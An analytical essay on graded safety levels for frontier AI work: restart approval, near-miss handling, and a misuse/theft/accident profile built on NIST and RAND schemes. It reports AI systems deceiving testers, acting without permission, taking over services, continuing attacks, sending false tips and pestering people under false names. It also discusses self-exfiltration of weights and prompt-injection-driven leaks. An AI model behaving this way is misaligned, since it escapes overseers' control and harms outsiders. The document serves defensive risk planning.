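The restart conditions mostly concerned precautions, but a model's behavior can also be a reason to hold back. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to push ahead without asking permission. OpenAI treated this as separate from the training pause and hopes to train the same base model further. Cancelling the release protects customers, but the model is still inside the company, so evidence that it exceeds its permissions more often should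 also lead to stricter precautions for internal use.

### Who should approve a restart

The people running a project understand it best, but they are poor judges of when to resume because they lose the most from a delay. In July OpenAI resumed its tests two days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Someone with no stake in the test results might have asked what else the agents had access to.

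OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This moves the decision outside the project, but it stays within a company whose revenue depends on the next model.

Three US agencies published voluntary practices for such work in October. They advise organisations to start or resume only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, and to bring in independent auditors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also advise staff to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. The checklist is sensible, but leadership's satisfaction is a weak test when the same leaders have promised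 a release date.

Outside assessors are the obvious alternative. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments will focus on training and internal use and will complement OpenAI's safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they will not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

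There are good reasons not to give outsiders a veto over everything. They know less about the systems, there are few of them, and a slow approval process would delay safety research as well as product work. Staff might also hesitate to report a small problem if doing so meant weeks of waiting. A team can therefore restart its own A1 work, and outside approval is required only at A4, where a wrong decision could be irreversible. As a compromise, at A3 outsiders test the repair but the company decides. If a company overrules its assessors, they should be free to say so publicly.

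A4 requires an outside body with the power to refuse the work, and no outside body currently has that power. OpenAI has proposed that developers show adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds before going further, but it has not defined the thresholds or how to pass them, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Until some body has the power to refuse, a developer following these levels would have to keep A4 work stopped.

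### How near misses change a level

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US practices count an event as a near miss if it stopped short of an incident that was about to happen or that people could reasonably have foreseen. An incident here is a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, excluding actions caused by an attacker's hidden instruction. A developer setting a level should record those excluded actions too, because they may show that a barrier failed, whoever caused the attempt.

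One near miss hardly changes the estimated rate of unauthorised actions. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on that rate is about 1 per cent, and an unauthorised action in the next run would raise it to only about 1.6 per cent. The near miss may reveal much more about containment. If an agent reaches the internet from a machine that everyone believed was offline, the assumed chance of stopping it was wrong, possibly by a factor of thousands.

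The response should therefore depend on what prevented the harm:

- If a planned barrier worked, the team records the attempt, updates the rate and can usually keep the level.
- If luck or an outsider's vigilance prevented the harm, the barrier has failed. The work stops and moves up a level until someone has repaired the barrier and tested it.
- If the model stopped by itself, the barrier has also failed, and the team should not count the model's restraint as a replacement.

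Anthropic's evidence supports the last rule. Its internal research model stopped an attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

First explanations can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their conduct reckless, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. A company that had lowered its precautions because of the July account would have had to raise them again. It is safer to raise a level on the first plausible evidence and lower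 it only after the investigation.

Lowering a level also requires a clean record long enough to support the lower level under the 3/n rule, and someone must have checked the records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, notes that a made-up tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Two months without a known accident may therefore only mean that nobody has checked.

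The US agencies ask developers to share near misses voluntarily with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency. Pooled reports would help with rare events, since a failure that one company sees once a year may be happening every month across the industry. The reports would be more useful if each one gave the number and length of the runs, which model was used and what it could access, because nobody can calculate an incident rate without those details. Each developer would still need to start a new count after changing the model, its tools or its task, since a clean record with the old combination may not apply to the new one.

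## How to combine misuse, theft and accident in one scheme

Levels A1 to A4 cover only accidents. A frontier developer also has to guard against misuse of its models and theft of their weights. A scheme could give each job separate grades for misuse, weight theft and accident, much as biologists separate biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use oversight.

Combining three grades makes sense only if each measures one kind of thing and can change independently of the others. Each grade should also determine which precautions the company takes.

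### A profile of three grades

US government agencies already describe their computer systems in this way. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), an agency grades the harm from each of three kinds of failure as low, moderate or high. Confidentiality fails when somebody sees information they shouldn't, integrity when somebody wrongly changes or destroys it, and availability when people can't get to it.

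One of NIST's examples is a power plant that supplies a large military base. The sensor readings in its control system are not secret, but a false reading or an outage could be disastrous, so the managers grade integrity and availability as high. They first grade confidentiality as low, then raise it to moderate because a breach could reveal how the system itself works.

An AI profile can have the same form, (misuse, theft, accident), with each risk graded from 1 to 4. The grades below are illustrative, and no company or regulator uses them. The last column gives shortened entry conditions for A1 to A4.

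| Grade | Misuse | Theft | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with access could do little harm that they couldn't do without the model | A copy would be worth little to an attacker, or anyone can already download the weights | The system can act only on a disposable machine |
| 2 | Many people could cause limited harm, or a few named people could cause serious harm | A copy would attract opportunistic criminals | An agent works unattended on systems that matter, but staff could undo the damage |
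| 3 | Many people could cause serious harm, or a few named people could cause a catastrophe | A copy would attract organised criminals or a disloyal employee | An agent might defeat ordinary isolation, has its safeguards off, or could harm outsiders |
| 4 | Many people could cause a catastrophe | A copy would attract a capable state | A failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, or nobody can show that containment would hold |

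For misuse and theft, the assessor grades the danger before counting the precautions. Otherwise a company could grade a well-filtered model as harmless and conclude that it didn't need the filters. Accidents are a partial exception, because running a model with its safeguards off is part of the planned work.

### Why some profiles have no order

Suppose a company has published the weights of a model that could help people make dangerous pathogens. Inside the company, an agent built on the same model works unattended on business records, which staff can restore from backups. The profile is (4, 1, 2). A second company keeps its model private and turns the classifiers off to test how well it can hack, which gives a profile of (2, 3, 3).

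One profile outranks another if it is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. So (3, 3, 3) outranks (2, 3, 3). But (4, 1, 2) is worse than (2, 3, 3) on misuse and better on theft and accident, so neither outranks the other.

Just over half of all pairs of different profiles cannot be ranked, because each profile is higher than the other on at least one axis. Four grades on three axes make 64 profiles, which form 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. On a single axis, there are 10 ways for one grade to be at least as high as another, so on three axes there are 10³ = 1,000. Subtracting the 64 cases in which the two profiles are identical leaves 936 pairs that can be ranked and 1,080 that cannot.

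Adding the grades would produce a meaningless ranking, because the numbers only put the grades in order. The totals here are 7 and 8, which would make the hacking test the more dangerous job. Renaming grade 4 as grade 10 would keep the grades in the same order, but it would raise the first total to 13 and flip the ranking. Adding the grades would make sense if all three measured the same quantity, such as expected deaths per year, but the accident rates from 2026 are too unreliable to do that sum with confidence.

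Using the highest grade as the overall level avoids arithmetic but discards too much information. Both (4, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 4) would become "level 4", although the first company has to worry about what strangers do with its model and the second about what its own agent can access. The level alone would not be enough to choose precautions for either company.

US agencies differ on whether to combine separate grades into one. According to *Selecting security control baselines*, an online copy of NIST guidance, a later federal standard uses the highest of an agency's three grades to choose its security controls. CNSS (2014), which writes the equivalent rules for national security systems, did not adopt that step. Using the highest grade would put the power plant as a whole in the "high" class, even though its managers graded confidentiality only as moderate.

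US government agencies used one "level of assurance" for the whole process of online identity until NIST (2017) replaced it with separate levels for checking who someone is, for logging in, and for passing a login from one organisation to another. The old scale tied strong logins to strong identity checks, so agencies had to collect and protect personal information they didn't need. Agencies can now offer strong login security to people who use a pseudonym (NIST, 2022). A single AI safety level could cause similar waste, for example if a company had to keep a harmless model under heavy security because it wanted to let the model edit important code.

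The highest grade is still useful within one axis. In another of NIST's examples, a purchasing system holds both sensitive contract information and routine records, and the agency takes the higher grade separately for each kind of failure. Similarly, a company that stores two models on one server can protect the server to the higher of their two theft grades. It could also use the highest grade in a profile to decide how senior the work's approver should be.

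### Access, asset and activity

Misuse depends on the access a company offers, theft on the weights it stores, and accident on the work it is doing.

The risk of misuse depends on who has access, so it differs greatly between a model offered to the public and the same model offered to ten vetted scientists. The risk of theft depends on how much a copy would be worth and to whom, not on the terms of access, which a thief who takes the file can ignore. The risk of an accident depends on the tools and permissions the system has, how many copies run, and for how long.

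In its 2023 policy, Anthropic partly made this division by separating the asset from its use. It labelled its containment measures "required to store model weights" and its deployment measures as required for internal or external use. But "use" covers both a stranger asking for help with a weapon and an agent rewriting the company's software, and these need different precautions. Splitting use into access and activity gives the three axes.

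The grades on all three axes tend to rise together when a company trains a stronger model, because a more capable model is usually more useful to criminals, more valuable to thieves and harder to contain. The axes are still separate because the company can change who can access the model, how it is stored or what work it does without changing the model itself.

### One model in three settings

The weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers would attract organised criminals, though probably not a determined effort by a state.

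| Setting | Misuse | Theft | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are in storage and nobody is running the model | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Five named testers measure its hacking ability with the classifiers off | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Twenty named engineers run it as an agent that can change any company code | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In storage, the model has no users and does no work, so theft is the only serious concern. During the test, a dishonest tester could misuse it, but the company knows who the testers are. The accident grade rises by two because the agent's safeguards are off and it is attempting attacks.

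When the model is used as an internal agent, its classifiers are back on, but its accident grade rises again. The company's code includes the software that trains and tests later models, and nobody can show that staff would find a harmful change the agent had hidden there. No outside body yet has the power to refuse A4 work, so the company would have to change the job. It could limit the agent to proposing changes to one product and have a person review each change before it takes effect. The accident grade might then fall to 3, while the misuse and theft grades stayed the same.

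If the company gave this restricted agent to its 3,000 employees, the misuse grade would rise to 3, because many people could use it to cause serious harm. Publishing the weights would change the theft grade. A company that set one level for the model when training finished would have to choose between excessive precautions while the model was in storage and weak ones once the agent started work.

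The theft grade stays at 3 throughout, but the weights become harder to protect as the company runs them on more machines. If the testers used a "helpful-only" version, that would be a separate file with its own theft grade. That grade might well be the same, since a thief can often remove the safety training from the ordinary weights.

### RAND's security levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, contains the most developed scale for any of the three axes. The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of the data, computing power and expertise that went into training. A thief with the weights needs little more than computing power to run the model.

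RAND interviewed 32 experts and built its scale in four steps:

1. It sorted attacking operations into five categories by their resources and skill. Each category has all the capacities of those below it.
2. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, which include exploiting old software, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons.
3. Experts helped to score how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company.
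4. It put each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it guards against, meaning a score above 1. It then adjusted the lists with the experts.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks with no particular target | Access controls, multifactor authentication and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres and outside security reviews |
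| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

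RAND's security levels have a natural order because they rank attackers, and a defence that stops a strong attacker should also stop a weak one. Accidents can't be ranked as neatly, because an agent's capability doesn't determine how reckless it is. RAND's order is less neat at SL3, which covers both insiders and outside criminals. The measures against these two groups only partly overlap, and RAND included both sets.

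Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. As RAND points out, a thief can still get the weights from a company with otherwise excellent security if there is a less secure copy elsewhere. This is another reason not to add grades together, because a total would let a company offset poor security with good user filters.

RAND doesn't specify which models need which security level, so a company needs both a theft grade for the weights and a security level for its defences. Theft grades 1 to 3 match SL1 to SL3, and grade 4 covers SL4 and SL5. A company could equally use all five of RAND's levels, since the axes don't need the same number of levels. For example, an old security manual from the US Director of Central Intelligence had five levels for confidentiality and three for integrity. Anthropic's current policy links hazard to defence by recommending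 security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help design novel weapons or automate research.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. The newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has been trying to turn SL5 into a standard that AI companies could adopt.

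The techniques and know-how behind better models are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to them and again proposes five levels, this time based on 44 methods of attack. A company can put weights on a guarded server, but an insight can leak in a short conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen. A theft grade should therefore specify which asset it covers, and a company may need one grade for its weights and another for its research.

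### Whether theft is a harm at all

A critic could object that stealing model weights directly harms only the company that owns them. Other people are harmed later, when a malicious holder uses the weights in an attack or a careless one loses control of an agent. Anthropic's current policy treats theft as a route to harm. If theft matters only because it leads to misuse and accidents, a scheme that lists all three seems to count the same danger twice.

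The critic is right that theft is a route to harm, but so are misuse and accident. The harms are things like deaths and ruined computers. Counting a danger twice would distort a total, but nobody should be adding the grades. A company that wants to keep criminals from using its model has to control both who can log in and who can copy the model file, and different teams do these jobs.

It helps to grade the routes separately because the same model can pose a greater risk of the same harm through one route than through another. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, one of its reasons was that the weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. One could dispute this, since a thief might publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded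 model at once, but separate grades make it easy to see where the disagreement lies.

If a thief carelessly runs a stolen copy of a model and it damages a stranger's computer, the thief has had an accident. The developer should record the event as theft and list the damage as a consequence, because the developer was not running the copy.

### A model that copies out its own weights

A misaligned model might send its own weights to a computer outside the company. The result would look like theft, and the EU's Code of Practice sets the same reporting deadline for both events. By the five questions used earlier, it would be an accident because no person took the weights.

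Deciding which precautions apply is harder. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists theft by a state and escape by a rogue system as separate dangers, and describes RAND's levels as protection against human thieves. Some of RAND's measures would also work against a model. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a hardware limit on outgoing data slows any copying, whether a person or a model starts it. At 1 megabyte per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 23 days. But guards at the door and background checks on staff do nothing to stop an agent that is already working inside and has a valid password.

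When the company sets an agent's accident grade, it should count access to the weights as part of the agent's reach. An agent that can read its own weights should get a higher accident grade than one that can't, even though the weights are no more valuable to a thief. Treating the agent as an untrusted insider also lets the security team use some of the same tools for agents and human insiders. Anthropic, for example, plans to collect logs of all critical development work and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including its AI systems.

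### Precautions that help or hinder each other

That log would serve two axes, but this doesn't show that they are the same. Safety and security measures in biology overlap in the same way, and GovAI observes that even there, each measure mainly serves one or the other.

Overlap can create false confidence, because a company might test a precaution against one danger and assume that it works against another. NIST warns agencies about this in its identity guidance. More research into whether a passport is genuine can't replace comparing the holder's face with the photo, because a thief may be holding a genuine passport. In AI, a filter that catches users who ask for malware might miss an agent that writes malware to finish its own task. A company should test a shared precaution separately for each axis that relies on it. If the precaution fails, the company may lose protection on more than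 one axis.

The axes can also require conflicting measures. Preventing theft usually means letting fewer people near a model, while good accident prevention often requires more people to examine it. RAND's measures for SL4 include preventing third-party access, but A3 and A4 both rely on outsiders to check the work.

The company can often satisfy both by specifying more precisely what each side needs. Outside testers need to run the model and read its logs, which they can do on the company's premises without a copy of the weights. From SL3 upwards, RAND already calls for authorised staff to work through software that makes copying difficult, and testers could use the same software. They would still learn something about the company's defences, so some conflict would remain.

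Sharing information safely is harder than sharing access safely. Anthropic used to promise that all staff with regular clearance would see its unredacted risk reports. In July 2026 it changed the promise to at least 200 employees, because some of the material was sensitive and the company was growing. Most staff now get a version with minimal redactions. The change probably reduces the risk of a leak, but fewer people can notice a mistake in the full argument.

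A company can't avoid these choices by picking the highest grade everywhere. NIST points out that higher levels bring more complexity, overhead and potential for failure. At the top two levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, staff might have to work in isolated buildings and accept limits on remote work, travel and communication. Those limits would make it harder for a safety team to get outside help.

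### Open release and competition

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, RAND sees no value in protecting particular copies. In *Security*, a talk about protecting weights, the speaker sets open weights aside as "a whole other situation". It may seem odd for a safety scheme to include an axis for theft when that axis no longer applies once a company publishes its weights.

The profile works fairly well for open-weight releases, provided nobody mistakes a lower theft grade for an improvement. Suppose the model's profile before release is (3, 3, 2). After release, the theft grade falls to 1, but the misuse grade may rise to 4, because anyone can remove the safeguards and the company can no longer cut off a dangerous user. NTIA, a US government agency, notes that use and misuse are harder to monitor with open weights than when people access a model through a company's own service. The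 company should grade the release beforehand, since it can't take the weights back.

NIST has a precedent for marking an axis as "not applicable". An agency can do this only for confidentiality, and only when the information is public. It can't do so for a whole computer system, because every system contains something that needs protection. Likewise, a company that has published one model still has unreleased models and research methods to protect. NTIA describes openness as a spectrum, since a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data or the code.

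Harms from competition don't fit on any of the axes, because they need not involve a thief, a malicious user or a malfunctioning agent. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its 2023 policy described indirect harm through broader social processes as important but left it out of scope.

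Adding pressure from rivals as a fourth axis would not solve the problem, because that pressure is much the same for every job in the company. An assessor can examine a job's access, weights and activity before work begins. Competitive pressure mainly affects a profile by tempting people to choose grades that are too low, so the company can have someone with no stake in the release date check the grades. Slowing the competition itself would take government action or agreements between companies, which no safety level can replace.

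### A grid of harms and routes

Another design would list harms in rows and the routes to them in columns, and grade each combination. Anthropic's current policy partly resembles such a grid, since its rows describe dangerous abilities or settings and its text names product use and theft as routes. For the hacking test described above, a grid might look like this.

| Harm | Through the access offered | Through stolen weights | Through the work itself |
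|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Damage to outside computers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| False evidence about a model's safety | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Highest grade in the column | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The bottom row of the grid is the profile, which gives each route its highest grade across all the harms. Under NIST's method, an agency does the same calculation when it grades several types of information and takes the highest grade for each kind of failure. A company could therefore use the grid as its working notes and the profile as a summary.

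The grid is more useful for choosing precautions because it shows whether a thief would want the model for hacking or for biology, which a theft grade of 3 doesn't. It also lets a biologist grade one row and a security specialist another.

Listing scenarios in advance works best for misuse and theft, where assessors can ask what an attacker would want. Accidents are harder to list this way. In AISI's tests, an agent pestered a software maintainer under false names, and few assessors would have thought to include a row for that. For the accident column, it is safer to start with what the agent can access and then ask who might be harmed.

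The grid also takes much more work, because six harms and three routes make 18 grades that each need evidence. A company in a hurry would guess at many of them. A sensible compromise is to give every job a profile and fill in the grid only when a grade in the profile reaches 3 or 4.

### A checklist

A company or regulator can use the table below to check that a scheme keeps the three axes separate. Each axis needs its own hazard, threshold, precautions and test.

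| | Misuse | Theft | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A person uses the access they have to cause harm | A person copies the weights without permission | The company's work harms or endangers someone, though nobody intended it |
| Threshold for a higher grade | More people get access, or the same people could do more harm with it | A copy becomes valuable to a stronger kind of attacker | The agent gains reach or ability, or the work removes a safeguard |
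| Precautions | Checks on users, filters and monitoring of accounts | The measures for the matching RAND level | The measures for the matching accident level |
| Test | Experts try to get dangerous help past the filters | A hired team tries to steal the weights, with and without an insider's help | People and agents try to break the containment from inside |

The scheme also needs rules for combining the axes:

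1. **Summaries.** Publish all three grades and never a total. Take the highest grade only within one axis, or to decide who must approve the work.
2. **Changes.** Grade the job again whenever the access, the weights or the work changes, and not only when the company trains a new model.
3. **Events on two axes.** After classifying each step of the event, review the grade on every axis where a precaution failed. Suppose an intruder hides an instruction in a document, and an internal agent reads it and sends the weights to the intruder. The main entry is theft, because a person took the weights. But the agent also exceeded its permissions, so the company should review the accident grade as well.
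4. **Conflicts.** If two axes call for opposite precautions, first look for an arrangement that satisfies both, such as letting testers use the model without a copy of it. If there is none, reduce the job until there is. If that fails too, someone outside both teams should decide which precaution gives way and record the reason, with priority to whichever prevents harm that nobody could undo. At grade 4 on either axis, the work should not start until the company has resolved the conflict.
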